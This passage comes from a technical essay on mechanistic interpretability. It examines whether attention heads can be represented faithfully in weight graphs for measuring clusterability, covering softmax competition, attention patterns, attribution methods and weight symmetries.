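This gives 0.8 when c is 1 and 0.5 when c is 2. A clustering algorithm could also put both nodes in one cluster. The coupling edge would then be internal, but two of the head's weights would cross between clusters, so C would be (2 + c²) / (4 + c²), which is 0.6 when c is 1 and 0.75 when c is 2. Separate clusters give the higher score only when c is below √2. The choice of c therefore determines both how modular the head looks and whether it belongs to one cluster or two.

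None of the head's four matrices contains this number. One could compute it from the weights, for example by multiplying the norms of the QK and OV products, which gives 1 for the example head. But if every weight in the head doubles, each product's norm becomes 4 and the rule gives c = 16, so C falls from 0.8 to 0.06 with the nodes kept apart. If c stays at 1, C rises to 16/17, or 0.94, so training that rewarded C could raise it partly by making all the other weights larger.

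Taking the fourth root of the product of norms would avoid both problems, because c would double when the weights double and C would stay at 0.8. But twice the fourth root would scale equally well, and would make C 0.5. Measuring the effect in a running model would not give a single value either, because the size of the effect depends on the text.

### A separate baseline for each graph

A higher clusterability score after splitting heads is not evidence that the network is modular, because the score can rise just from adding nodes. Without coupling edges, a researcher can always put both nodes of a head in the cluster that held the single node, so the best score in the split graph is never lower than in the whole-head graph. Giving every weight its own node would raise the score to 1 for any network.

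The remedy is to compute Filan and colleagues' shuffled baseline separately for each graph. In the example head, shuffling the entries of each matrix moves its one non-zero weight to a random coordinate, which is equally likely to be in A or B. The four weights can therefore fall into the two clusters in 16 equally likely ways. The table gives the best available score for each graph, with the coordinates' clusters and the coupling weight held fixed.

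| Graph | Example head | Average of shuffles | Shuffles that score at least as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-head | 0.50 | 0.69 | All |
| Split, no coupling edge | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1 in 4 |
| Split, c = 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 3 in 4 |
| Split, c = 2 | 0.75 | 0.84 | All |

Even the perfect score is weak evidence of structure, since a quarter of the random arrangements match it. The score of 0.75 in the last row and the whole-head score of 0.50 are both the lowest their graphs allow, so the difference between them isn't evidence of more structure. In a real head, with thousands of weights, scores would vary much less by chance, but a network would still have to be compared with its own shuffles in the same graph.

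The shuffling should also happen before the matrices are multiplied. A QK product in GPT-2 small has 768 × 768 entries but comes from only 64 channels, so its rank is at most 64. Shuffling the entries of the product would almost certainly give a matrix of much higher rank than a head of that size could produce.

Formulas for random matrices are less safe to use than shuffles. Yamagiwa and colleagues derived the distribution of the projection kernel for random subspaces and compared it with the values for 16 pairings of weight types, such as output with query. Even the pairing that best matched the formula had a noticeably different spread. They advise caution with significance tests based on the formula and recommend a baseline built from the observed weights.

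### How separate are the two circuits?

The argument for two nodes comes from the algebra of the head. Elhage and colleagues describe which tokens a head reads from as "completely separable" from what it reads and how it writes it. A researcher could replace the attention pattern with any other without changing the OV product, and vice versa.

Separating the circuits is useful because, in a model with only attention heads, fixing the attention patterns makes the output scores a linear function of the input tokens (ignoring normalisation). The OV nodes then behave like ordinary linear layers, which weight graphs represent well. Value composition is also linear when the patterns are fixed, so two value-composed heads act like a single "virtual" head. Its attention pattern is the product of their patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. Query and key composition can't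 be simplified this way because they change the attention patterns.

Some evidence from trained weights also supports the division. In GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the overlap between query and key subspaces differed clearly from the random distribution, while the overlap of either with value subspaces was much closer to random. The two circuits therefore show little tendency to read the same directions of the residual stream.

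But a head copies from the tokens that matched its query, so a key and a value have an effect together only if they are at the same token. When the example head wrote 4.52, the key of 2 and the value of 5 were both at the earlier token. If the 2 moves to the current token, whose value is 1, each coordinate still has the same total across the text, but the current token now gets most of the attention, and the head writes only 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1, or about 1.48. Neither graph records that the 2 and the 5 have to be at the same token.

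Elhage and colleagues describe a consequence of this arrangement in one-layer models. They read each head as a table of skip-trigrams, which are patterns made of a source token a somewhere earlier in the text, the current token b and a possible next token c. A head can represent them only in the factored form

f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) · f₂(a, c)

where f₁ comes from the QK circuit and f₂ from the OV circuit. (Strictly, the softmax makes f₁ depend on the other available tokens as well.) The source token appears in both factors, but the current token and the next token never appear together.

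Suppose one head learns the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The source token is "keep", so f₁ must be positive for both "in" and "at", and f₂ must be positive for both "mind" and "bay". If each value of f₁ is 2 and each value of f₂ is 3, the head contributes:

| Current token | Next token "mind" | Next token "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| "in" | 6 | 6 |
| "at" | 6 | 6 |

The head therefore also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Different values wouldn't prevent this, because in any table of this form the product of the two correct entries equals the product of the two wrong ones. If both correct entries are positive, the wrong ones can't both be zero. Two heads could avoid the error by learning one phrase each. Elhage and colleagues report seeing such errors often, though they did not measure how much the errors reduced the model's accuracy.

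These errors support the claim that the circuits are separate, since an OV circuit with access to the current token could output "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". They also show that the head needs both circuits, because if either factor is zero for "keep", the head contributes nothing to either phrase. This dependence varies by source token, since a head may have two large factors for "keep" and only one for another word. A single coupling edge per head reduces all of these cases to one number.

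Adhikari's simplest model, with one layer and one head, has a related limitation. It gave each of the two names a probability of about 0.5. The model always predicts from the same marker token at the end of the sequence, so b never changes. The head's score for a name therefore can't depend on whether that name appears again, so the head could copy names but couldn't select the right one. A model with two heads in its single layer solved the task perfectly.

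An update in the Transformer Circuits Thread gives a reason to keep a head's query-key (QK) and output-value (OV) circuits together even when they read different directions. It describes a replacement attention layer trained with a penalty on the weights. The update argues that this penalty favours splitting independent skip-trigrams into separate heads but keeping an induction mechanism in one head, even if its QK and OV circuits act in mostly disjoint subspaces. A graph that clusters nodes by shared directions would tend to separate those circuits, although the mechanism needs both. Individual heads may not be the right boundaries either, since *Interpreting Language Model Parameters (2026)* finds components of the value and output matrices spread across several heads.

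## Can softmax and mixing across tokens be written as edge weights?

Each edge in a weight graph needs one fixed number, but none of a head's matrices contains one for the edge coupling its QK and OV nodes. This is because the head's score multiplies two inputs together, its softmax compares all the tokens in view, and its weights act at every position without fixing which token to read. Several methods can recover the missing numbers, but most need text as well as weights.

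### A score depends on two inputs at once

An entry of the QK product relates three quantities (the two coordinates it multiplies and the score), while an ordinary edge relates only two. To use ordinary edges, the split graph joins each coordinate to the QK node separately, so it doesn't record which coordinates are multiplied together.

Consider a head with two channels, whose query reads coordinates 1 and 3 and whose key reads coordinates 2 and 4, all with weight 1. The channels can pair 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, which keeps both products inside a cluster, or 1 with 4 and 3 with 2, which makes both products mix the clusters. The QK node has the same four edges in either case, but the dot product of the query and key can differ. If coordinate 1 at the receiving token and coordinate 2 at the source token are both 1, and all other coordinates are 0, the dot product is 1 with the first pairing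 and 0 with the second.

The relation becomes more complicated when earlier heads supply the inputs. Elhage and colleagues write the scores of a second-layer head as a sum of terms with three factors each. Two factors describe how earlier heads moved the query's and the key's information between tokens, and the third is a matrix that describes how the two combine. In an induction head, the important term leaves the query's information in place, moves the key's information forward by one token, and matches identical tokens. A single edge weight could record only the size of this term.

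The QK product can also depend on token position. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) note in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding position, change the query and key transformations from one position to the next. A head that uses these embeddings therefore has a different QK product for each distance between two tokens.

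### Softmax makes tokens compete

The attention weights for one position sum to 1, so a head can attend more to one token only by attending less to others. In the first section, the example head gave the earlier token an attention weight of 0.88 and wrote 4.52. Suppose the text also contains a second earlier token, holding (0, 2, 0, 0), which also scores 2. The three attention weights are then about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, and the head writes only 2.40. The original earlier token's weight has nearly halved, although its key and the query have not changed.

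Adding the same amount to every score has no effect, because the softmax divides it out. So if every token holds the same number in coordinate 2, even a large key weight in the example head does nothing, though a weight graph would still show it as a strong edge.

Elhage and colleagues warn that QK weights aren't comparable between queries, and they see no clearly right way to normalise them. This is awkward for clustering, which depends on comparing edges by size.

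### The weights don't fix which token the head reads

Elhage and colleagues write the output of a head at all tokens together as

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OV) x

where x contains the residual stream at every token and A is the attention pattern. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The connection from coordinate c at token j to coordinate a at token i therefore has weight Aᵢⱼ · (W_OV)ₐ꜀.

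In the example head's original two-token text, coordinate 3 of the earlier token connects to coordinate 4 of the current token with weight 0.88, and coordinate 3 of the current token connects to the same coordinate with weight 0.12. The earlier token can attend only to itself, so the connection from its coordinate 3 to its coordinate 4 has weight 1. Different text would change these three weights but not W_OV.

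A weight graph has one node for each coordinate, rather than one for each coordinate at each token, so it can't represent the attention pattern A. This doesn't matter for some heads. Elhage and colleagues show that a convolution is a sum of Kronecker products, each with a fixed pattern that picks one relative position. A head that always attends to the previous token therefore works like one position of a convolutional filter. A head that attends to the subject of the sentence, for example, has no such fixed pattern.

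The missing pattern is also less of a problem for clusterability than it might seem. If a coordinate belongs to the same cluster at every token, then for one head

C = (Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ² · inside squared weight of W_OV) / (Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ² · total squared weight of W_OV)

and the pattern cancels. It matters only when a score combines several heads, because each head's squared weight is then multiplied by its own Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ². A position that attends to a single token adds 1 to that sum, while a position that attends equally to 100 tokens adds only 0.01. A weight graph counts both fully, so it overstates heads that spread their attention widely.

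### What frozen attention patterns leave out

The Kronecker form is a linear function of x only while A is fixed, as it is when researchers freeze the attention patterns from a normal run. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) combines frozen OV circuits with transcoders, which replace feed-forward layers with sparsely active units. The resulting graph is exactly linear for a given input, and one forward and one backward pass are enough to find circuits in it.

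The frozen graph leaves out every influence that passes through a query or a key, so in the example head it has no connections from coordinates 1 and 2, which affect only the attention pattern.

How much this matters depends on how the model's internal state is changed. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports results from activation patching, which replaces the state on one prompt with the state from another. Swapping the whole state kept 0.90 of its effect when the attention weights were frozen. Steering vectors, which push the state in a chosen direction, also acted mostly through the values. But when an intervention was trained to swap only part of the state, its effects outside the intended route ran largely through the attention weights.

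The 0.90 suggests that a frozen graph can be a good approximation for states that occur naturally, but the attention pattern may still matter in a particular task. For example, a frozen graph of an induction head shows that the head copied a token, but not how it chose that token.

### How strongly the query affects the output

We can use calculus to find the size of the missing influence for a small change in the query, holding the keys and values fixed. At one receiving position with attention weights Aⱼ, keys kⱼ and values vⱼ, the head's result is r = Σⱼ Aⱼ vⱼ.

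1. A small change in the query changes each score in proportion to that token's key. Since the weights must still sum to 1, only the difference from the average key matters. With k̄ = Σⱼ Aⱼ kⱼ for the attention-weighted average, the derivative of each attention weight is

   ∂Aⱼ/∂q = Aⱼ (kⱼ − k̄) / √d

   *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) proves this formula for a slightly more general kind of attention.

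2. Multiplying by the values and adding up gives the derivative of the result:

   ∂r/∂q = (1/√d) Σⱼ Aⱼ vⱼ (kⱼ − k̄)ᵀ

3. The weighted differences from the average key sum to zero, so subtracting r from every value changes nothing:

   ∂r/∂q = (1/√d) Σⱼ Aⱼ (vⱼ − r)(kⱼ − k̄)ᵀ = Cov_A(v, k) / √d

The sensitivity is the attention-weighted covariance of values and keys across tokens, divided by the square root of the key dimension. *Echo* (2026) reaches the same result in matrix form. Multiplying by the query and output matrices expresses it in residual-stream coordinates as W_O Cov_A(v, k) W_Q / √d. This expression covers only the influence through the query. If the receiving token also attends to itself, changing its residual stream may change its key and value too.

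The covariance is zero if the head attends to just one token, because the keys and values then don't vary. It is also zero if all the attended tokens have the same value, because moving attention between them doesn't change the output. The query affects the output most when the head divides its attention between tokens whose keys and values vary together.

*Jeva* (2026) points out that the covariance matrix need not be symmetric, because keys and values are different vectors. Coordinate 1 can therefore strongly affect coordinate 4 without being affected by it, and the undirected edges of a weight graph can't represent this asymmetry.

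*Jeva* also gives an upper limit on the sensitivity that can be calculated without any text. If keys have length at most 1 and values have length at most R, the sensitivity is at most R divided by the temperature, which takes the place of √d. A limit like this could be used as the coupling edge's weight, but it would describe only the worst case. If all of a head's tokens have the same value, its query has no effect, yet the head would get the same limit as any other with the same R and temperature.

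### The example head at three queries

Suppose the example head attends from a destination token with key 0 and value 0, and the only other token is a source token with key 1 and value 1. The query is whatever coordinate 1 of the destination token holds, so the scores are q for the source and 0 for the destination. The head writes the source's attention weight, 1/(1 + e⁻𐞥), to coordinate 4. With two tokens, the covariance formula reduces to

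slope = A(1 − A) · (difference in keys) · (difference in values)

where A is the source's attention weight and both differences are 1. The table also gives the slopes for the source token's key and value. These are A(1 − A)q for the key and simply A for the value.

| Query | Output at coordinate 4 | Slope for the query (coordinate 1) | Slope for the source's key (coordinate 2) | Slope for the source's value (coordinate 3) |
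|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.105 | −0.210 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.210 | 0.881 |

Changing the query from −2 to 2 raises the output from 0.119 to 0.881, so cluster A affects cluster B even though no weight connects them.

If the destination's value were 1 instead of 0, the head, with the same weights, would write 1 whatever the query was, and the query's slope would be 0. So a correct edge from coordinate 1 to coordinate 4 would need a weight of 0.25 on one text, 0.105 on another and 0 on a third. The key's slope also changes sign with the query, because a larger key gets more attention when the query is positive and less when it is negative.

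### Averaging over text

One response is to average over many texts and use the averages as fixed edges. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) does this for attention patterns by measuring, for each head, the average attention from one vocabulary entry, such as "October", to another. The resulting table depends on the two entries but not on the rest of the text, and computing it takes a single pass through a corpus.

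They then replaced the attention in Pythia models of three sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, with these tables. Early in training, replacing every head left the models' loss on real text unchanged. Around the time induction heads appeared, the full models and their averaged versions began to diverge, and the gap kept widening. Fixed edges could therefore describe attention well early in training but less well later.

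One difficulty is that multiplying an average attention weight by an average value ignores any correlation between them. Suppose a head gives a word attention 0.9 when its value is 1 and attention 0.1 when its value is 0, and both cases are equally common. The word's average contribution is 0.45, but multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Adler and colleagues found that attention did become correlated with the values it carries as the gap widened.

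The averages are still useful in a trained model. In models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, Adler and colleagues used the tables and the models' own feed-forward layers to predict how the average representation of each word changes from layer to layer. The heads that depart furthest from their averages include many that earlier researchers had linked to learning from context. A weight graph with averaged edges could include labels for these heads, which it describes least accurately.

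Averaging the slopes instead would include the influence of queries and keys. But slopes with opposite signs cancel: across the three queries in the table, the key's average slope is 0, although the key affects the output in two of the three cases. Averaging absolute values gives 0.14. (Methods that decompose a network's parameters face a similar choice between static and data-dependent measures of interaction.)

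Slopes also depend on the size of the activations. When the query is 0 in the example, coordinate 4 at the destination has a slope of 0.25 for coordinate 1 and of 0.5 for coordinate 3 at each of the two tokens. Using these as edges gives a clusterability of

C = (0.25 + 0.25) / (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.89

If the source's value is 10 instead of 1, the query's slope becomes 2.5 and the value slopes stay at 0.5. C falls to 0.07 even though the weights are the same. A clusterability score built from slopes would therefore need a fixed collection of text and a way to put the coordinates on a common scale.

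### Gradients and saturated attention

Attribution patching deals with scale by multiplying each slope by the change in a component between two prompts. The product estimates what would happen if the component took its value from the other prompt. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component. The estimate is reliable only if the slope stays roughly constant over the change, and for queries and keys it often doesn't.

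In the first section, changing the example head's query from 1 to 0 lowered its output from 4.52 to 3, a fall of 1.52. The keys differed by 2 and the values by 4, so the slope was 0.105 × 2 × 4 = 0.84, which is also the fall that attribution patching would predict. The error can be much larger when the softmax is saturated, meaning that nearly all the attention goes to one token. In the head from the table, the slope at a query of 10 is about 0.00005. If the query fell to −10, attribution patching would predict a change of about 0.001, but the output would fall from almost 1 to almost 0.

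Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that this happens in practice. They compared each attention component's true effect with its estimate on Pythia-12B, and many queries and keys with large effects had very low estimates. In many of these cases, the attention weights changed a lot between the two prompts, which suggests saturation.

The correction recomputes the softmax exactly, using a query from one prompt and the keys from the other. It then multiplies the change in each attention weight by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight. In the example above, the attention weights move from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.5 and 0.5. With values of 5 and 1, the predicted change is −0.38 × 5 + 0.38 × 1, or −1.52. This prediction is exact because a single head's output is linear in its attention weights. In a full model, later layers still introduce some error.

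Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes, and in the test on Pythia-12B it greatly reduced the rate of false negatives among attention components. Kramár and colleagues also average absolute values across prompts, which prevents cancellation like that seen with the key's slope.

The corrected estimates are a better basis for edges than plain gradients. But they measure the effect of a particular swap, so the edges depend on which pairs of prompts the researcher chooses. If the query and the keys both change between prompts, the changes also have a joint effect that neither has alone. For example, if the query is 0 and the two keys are equal, changing only the query or only a key leaves the attention the same, but changing both shifts it.

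### Tracing scores to pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues explain the attention score before the softmax on a particular prompt. They extended the attribution graphs that Anthropic introduced earlier in 2025. The nodes of these graphs are features, which are directions in the residual stream that often correspond to recognisable concepts. The edges are linear because the researchers freeze the attention patterns.

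The extension has two parts. *Head loadings* divide each edge among the heads that carry it, with the share of each head depending on its OV product and its attention weight. *QK attributions* divide a head's score among pairs of features. If the residual stream at the receiving token is a sum of features u_f with strengths a_f, and the stream at the source token is a sum of features u_g with strengths a_g, then

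score = Σ_f Σ_g a_f a_g (u_fᵀ W_QK u_g) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

The terms leave out the division by √d. Each term belongs to a pair of features, so the attribution keeps the pairing that the split graph loses.

Kamath and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The original attribution graph had a direct edge from the first "Sally" to the answer but didn't show why the model attended there. QK attributions showed that the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the key side only, the model predicted common aunt names instead of "Sally".

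In another test the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. Tracing the OV side led back to generic features on the word "banana", which did little to explain why the model said "Yes" for yellow and "No" for red. The answer depended on which heads carried the information. One set attended to "banana" when the colour matched the fruit, and another when it didn't. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A graph with frozen attention patterns couldn't predict this, because queries have no effect in it.

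QK attributions explain attention scores rather than attention weights. To explain why a head attended to one token, a researcher may also need to know why the other tokens had lower scores. Kamath and colleagues compute attributions for all the tokens, but a researcher still has to inspect them manually to find which other tokens mattered. The number of feature pairs also grows quickly. With 100 active features at each token, a single score has 10,000 terms.

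*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reduce this number by dividing the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable, low-dimensional parts. A head's score is high when its query and key align within these parts.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, now provides graphs for Qwen3-1.7B with separate attention nodes. Selecting an attention node lists the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its attention. Each graph shows how a head's query, key and value routes work together on one prompt. The weight u_fᵀ W_QK u_g is the same on every prompt, but the features must be learned from data, and their strengths a_f and a_g depend on the text.

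### Edges with more than two ends

A hyperedge can join any number of nodes, so it can record the three-way relation directly. For a whole head, each hyperedge must join four coordinates: a, which the query reads; b, which the key reads; c, which the value reads; and e, which the output writes. A natural weight is the product of the two matrix entries, (W_QK)_ab · (W_OV)_ec.

In the original transformer, a head would have 512⁴ hyperedges, or about 69 billion, computed from 131,072 weights. Fortunately, clusterability doesn't require listing them. Count a hyperedge as internal only if all four ends are in the same cluster. Let P_m be the share of the QK product's squared entries with both ends in cluster m, and R_m the same share for the OV product. Then

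C = Σ_m P_m · R_m

The example head has one hyperedge, which joins all four coordinates. Its QK entry is in A and its OV entry is in B, so P_A = 1, R_A = 0, P_B = 0 and R_B = 1, and C is 0. The same head scored 1 in the split graph without a coupling edge, because that graph omitted the influence of cluster A on cluster B, which the hypergraph counts as a crossing.

However, a score of 0 isn't evidence of unusual mixing, because most shuffles also score 0. When we shuffle the four weights as before, all four ends fall in one cluster in only 2 of the 16 arrangements, so the average score is 0.125. A real head would need its own shuffled baseline here too.

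These weights describe a head without a softmax. The exponential of a score s is 1 + s + s²/2 + …, and each further power multiplies in two more coordinates, so an exact description would need hyperedges of unlimited size. The first few terms are a good approximation for small scores but not for large ones. For a score of 0.1, the first two terms give 1.1, close to the true 1.105, but for a score of 5, the first three give only 18.5, when the true value is about 148. The softmax then divides by the sum of the exponentials, which brings in coordinates from every other token the head can attend to.

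### Removing the softmax

Some researchers change the network instead. Linear attention uses the scores directly, so the head's result is r = Σⱼ (q · kⱼ) vⱼ. From the gradients in *2Mamba2Furious* (2026), its sensitivity to the query is

∂r/∂q = Σⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ

with no averages subtracted. Each token contributes separately, and the slope doesn't depend on the query. On the two tokens from the table, a linear version of the example head would write −2, 0 and 2 for queries of −2, 0 and 2, with a slope of 1 each time. If both tokens had value 1, the slope would still be 1, whereas with softmax it was 0.

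Dividing linear scores by their sum makes the tokens compete again. *2Mamba2Furious* also derives the gradients for this version, and they again contain an average. So the competition comes from the normalisation, and removing only the exponential doesn't get rid of it.

How much performance drops without softmax depends on the replacement and the task. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) concludes that none of the linear methods it considers matches softmax in accuracy on downstream tasks. *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers* (2023) reports better results with image models. Setting negative scores to zero and dividing the rest by the number of tokens came close to softmax or matched it in models from small to large. Because the divisor is fixed, each token's weight no longer depends on the other tokens' scores, but setting negative scores to zero still makes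 the head nonlinear.

In the post *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, language models with 500 million parameters that use bilinear layers and replace the softmax needed about 4% more training data than ordinary models to reach the same loss. The author estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better. The comparison also treats both kinds of model as equally fast per step, although softmax attention ran much faster because it used optimised code. These figures suggest that the changes may reduce performance only slightly at this size, but they are weak evidence about much larger models.

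Another option is to fix the attention patterns before training. Adler and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which Raganato and colleagues used fixed positional patterns for all but one head in each encoder layer of a translation model, without reducing translation quality. The OV products of the fixed heads would fit into a weight graph as easily as a convolution, and these heads would have no QK circuits to represent.

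None of these changes helps with existing models, because researchers would have to train new ones. A model with linear attention would have exact hyperedge weights that don't depend on the text. Its pairwise edges would still depend on the text, because the slope Σⱼ vⱼ kⱼᵀ contains the keys and values of the tokens in context.

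## Are a head's individual query, key and value weights fixed by what it computes?

A graph could go further than the split graph by making every channel a node, so that each query, key, value and output weight had its own edge. Weight graphs treat neurons this way. The approach works badly for attention heads because infinitely many sets of weights produce exactly the same head, a problem unrelated to softmax.

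### Different weights, same head

Take any invertible matrix M with one row and one column for each query channel. Multiply the query matrix by M, and multiply the key matrix by the inverse of M's transpose:

W_Q → M W_Q

W_K → (Mᵀ)⁻¹ W_K

The QK product doesn't change, because

(M W_Q)ᵀ (Mᵀ)⁻¹ W_K = W_Qᵀ Mᵀ (Mᵀ)⁻¹ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

A second invertible matrix N can go between the value and output matrices. Replacing W_V with N W_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹ leaves their product unchanged, because W_O N⁻¹ N W_V = W_O W_V. A head's output depends on its four matrices only through this product and the query-key product, so it stays the same on every text. Wolanowsky and colleagues call this freedom a general-linear symmetry, because invertible matrices form the general linear group. They prove that a whole language model computes the same function after such a change in every head.

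The example head has only one channel, so M is a single number. If M is 2, the query weight becomes 2 and the key weight becomes 1/2, and the attention scores stay the same. A head in the original transformer has 64 channels, so M and N have 4,096 entries each. The head's weights can therefore vary in 8,192 of their 131,072 dimensions without changing what the head computes.

When heads share keys and values, their weights can vary in fewer ways without changing what the heads compute. A change to a shared key matrix requires a matching change in every query matrix that uses it, so all the heads in a group must use the same M and the same N.

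Neurons in a feed-forward layer don't have this freedom, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons receive 1 and −1, and the function sets negative numbers to zero, so the outputs are 1 and 0. If we rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, apply the function and rotate back, the outputs are 1 and −1. We can reorder neurons without changing what the layer computes, but we can't mix them. In a head, the softmax acts only after the dot product has added the channels up into one score, so we can mix the channels without changing the score.

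### A rotation that halves clusterability

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, the first in cluster A and the second in cluster B, and a head has two query channels. Its query and key matrices are both the identity, so channel 1 reads only coordinate 1 and channel 2 reads only coordinate 2. If channel 1 is in A and channel 2 is in B, each matrix has a clusterability of 1.

Now let M rotate the channels by 45 degrees. For a rotation, the inverse of the transpose is the rotation itself, so the query and key matrices both become the matrix R with rows (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). Every squared entry is 0.5. Whichever cluster each channel joins, half of its squared weight crosses, and for each matrix

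C = (0.5 + 0.5) / (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5

Random weights would score about the same. But RᵀR is the identity, so the QK product and every attention score are unchanged.

An edge to a single channel therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of channels, and so does any clusterability score computed from such edges. Training that rewards a high score could raise it by rotating the channels, without making the head's computation more modular.

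Plain gradient descent gives little reason to think that a trained head's individual channels are meaningful. If we rotate the starting weights, every later step rotates with them, and training produces a rotated copy of the same head. Starting weights drawn from a normal distribution favour no direction, so the trained channels don't either. This argument doesn't apply to Adam, a very common optimiser, because Adam adjusts the step size of each weight separately. It could therefore favour some axes over others, but nothing guarantees that those axes line up with clusters.

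A researcher could check this by comparing a head with rotated copies of itself. In the two-channel case, rotating by an angle θ gives a clusterability equal to the larger of cos²θ and sin²θ, once each channel is assigned to its better cluster. The average over all angles is about 0.82, so the original score of 1 is higher than average. Shuffling entries, as Filan and colleagues do, is a different test, because a shuffled head computes something else. A researcher could also report the best score over all rotations, which doesn't depend on how training rotated the channels. The shuffled baseline would then need the same search, since searching raises every score.

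### Stretching and edge norms

The norm-based edges of the whole-head and split graphs combine all the channels, and a rotation doesn't change the length of a column of weights. In the two-channel case, each coordinate's edge to the QK node is √(1 + 1), or about 1.41, before and after the rotation.

But M can also stretch. Multiply the example head's query weight by 3 and divide its key weight by 3. The head still writes 4.52 on the two-token text from the first section. In the whole-head graph with the head in cluster A, however, clusterability rises from 0.5 to

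C = (9 + 1/9) / (9 + 1/9 + 1 + 1) = 0.82

With a factor of 10 instead of 3, the score is 0.98. In the split graph, both edges of the example head's QK node are in A, so the score doesn't change. But if a QK node's query read from A and its key from B, the factor of 3 would raise the node's score from 0.5 to 0.99.

This problem has a fairly clean solution, which is to pick the version of the head with the smallest total squared weight. For one channel, this makes the query and key weights equal in size. For several, write the QK product in its singular value decomposition, U S Vᵀ, and set

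W_Q = S^½ Uᵀ and W_K = S^½ Vᵀ

keeping only the non-zero singular values. If the query and key matrices have full rank, every other version with the same total is a rotation or reflection of this one, and neither changes the edge norms. The edge between coordinate c and the QK node is then

√( Σᵣ σᵣ (U_cr² + V_cr²) )

where σᵣ is the r-th singular value. The same method works for the value and output matrices. An ordinary penalty on squared weights pushes a model towards this balanced form during training, but it is safer to compute the form than to assume that training reached it.

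### The residual stream has a basis too

The entries of the QK and OV products don't depend on M or N, so hyperedges based on them avoid the problem of channels. But the products' rows and columns still refer to coordinates of the residual stream, which may also be arbitrary.

Suppose a head's QK product has a single entry of 1, which pairs coordinate 1 with itself. Its clusterability is 1. If we rotate the residual stream by 45 degrees, and rotate everything that reads from it or writes to it to match, all four entries of the product become 0.5 in size, and clusterability falls to 0.5. (The two-channel head above wouldn't show this, because its QK product is the identity, which stays the same when the whole stream rotates.)

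Whether a model permits such a rotation depends on its normalisation. Dividing a vector by its length permits any rotation, because rotations preserve length. Most normalisation layers also multiply each coordinate by its own learned scale, which prevents the coordinates from mixing. Wolanowsky and colleagues therefore allow the stream's coordinates to be reordered but not mixed, and every layer must use the same order. Folding the scales into the next matrices, as Elhage and colleagues do, removes this obstacle.

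The normalisation's scale and shift are still worth folding into the weights that follow. Halving the scale and shift for one coordinate, and doubling every weight applied to it, leaves the function unchanged but doubles the corresponding edges. Wolanowsky and colleagues say their graphs don't handle this symmetry. Folding removes it because only the product of the scale and the weight remains.

### What rotary position embeddings change

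Rotary position embeddings restrict M considerably. They divide the query and key channels into pairs and treat each pair as a point in a plane. At every token, the model rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each plane. If Rᵢ is the matrix of all these rotations at position i, the score becomes

score(i, j) = (Rᵢ W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ (Rⱼ W_K xⱼ) / √d = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ Rⱼ₋ᵢ W_K) xⱼ / √d

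The query and key rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the tokens. The head therefore has a QK product for each distance t, W_Qᵀ R_t W_K, rather than a single one. At t = 0, this is the ordinary product W_Qᵀ W_K.

A change of channels now has to preserve the whole family. For query and key matrices of full rank, this requires

Mᵀ R_t (Mᵀ)⁻¹ = R_t for every distance t

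so Mᵀ must commute with all the rotations. If every plane turns at its own speed, the only matrices that do so keep the planes apart and, within each plane, rotate and scale. Each plane contributes two free numbers, an angle and a scale. A head with 64 channels has 32 planes, so the freedom between query and key shrinks from 4,096 numbers to 64.

In the two-channel head, doubling query channel 1 and halving key channel 1 leaves the ordinary QK product as the identity. But at a distance where rotary embeddings turn the plane by 90 degrees, the original head's product has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), while the rescaled head's has rows (0, −2) and (0.5, 0). With rotary embeddings, this change therefore alters the head's scores.

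Rotary embeddings don't rule out the 45-degree rotation, because it stays inside the plane formed by two channels. The rotation still lowers clusterability from 1 to 0.5 without changing what the head computes. Single channels are therefore poor nodes even with rotary embeddings, but a plane could be a node, with the norm over its two channels as its edge weight. If one plane reads only from cluster A and another only from cluster B, no change that preserves what the head computes can mix them. The scale within each plane can still vary, but a researcher could fix it by giving the plane's query and key weights equal norms.

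Some planes turn so slowly that the restriction hardly applies. At commonly used speeds, the slowest plane of a 64-channel head turns by less than 8 degrees over 1,000 tokens. Mixing two such planes would change the scores only slightly over short distances, so keeping them separate matters less than keeping two fast planes separate. If a model rotates only some of its channels, the remaining channels can still mix freely with each other.

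The model doesn't rotate values, so N can still be any invertible matrix, and the value and output channels are as arbitrary as before.

### Sparse weights pick out channels

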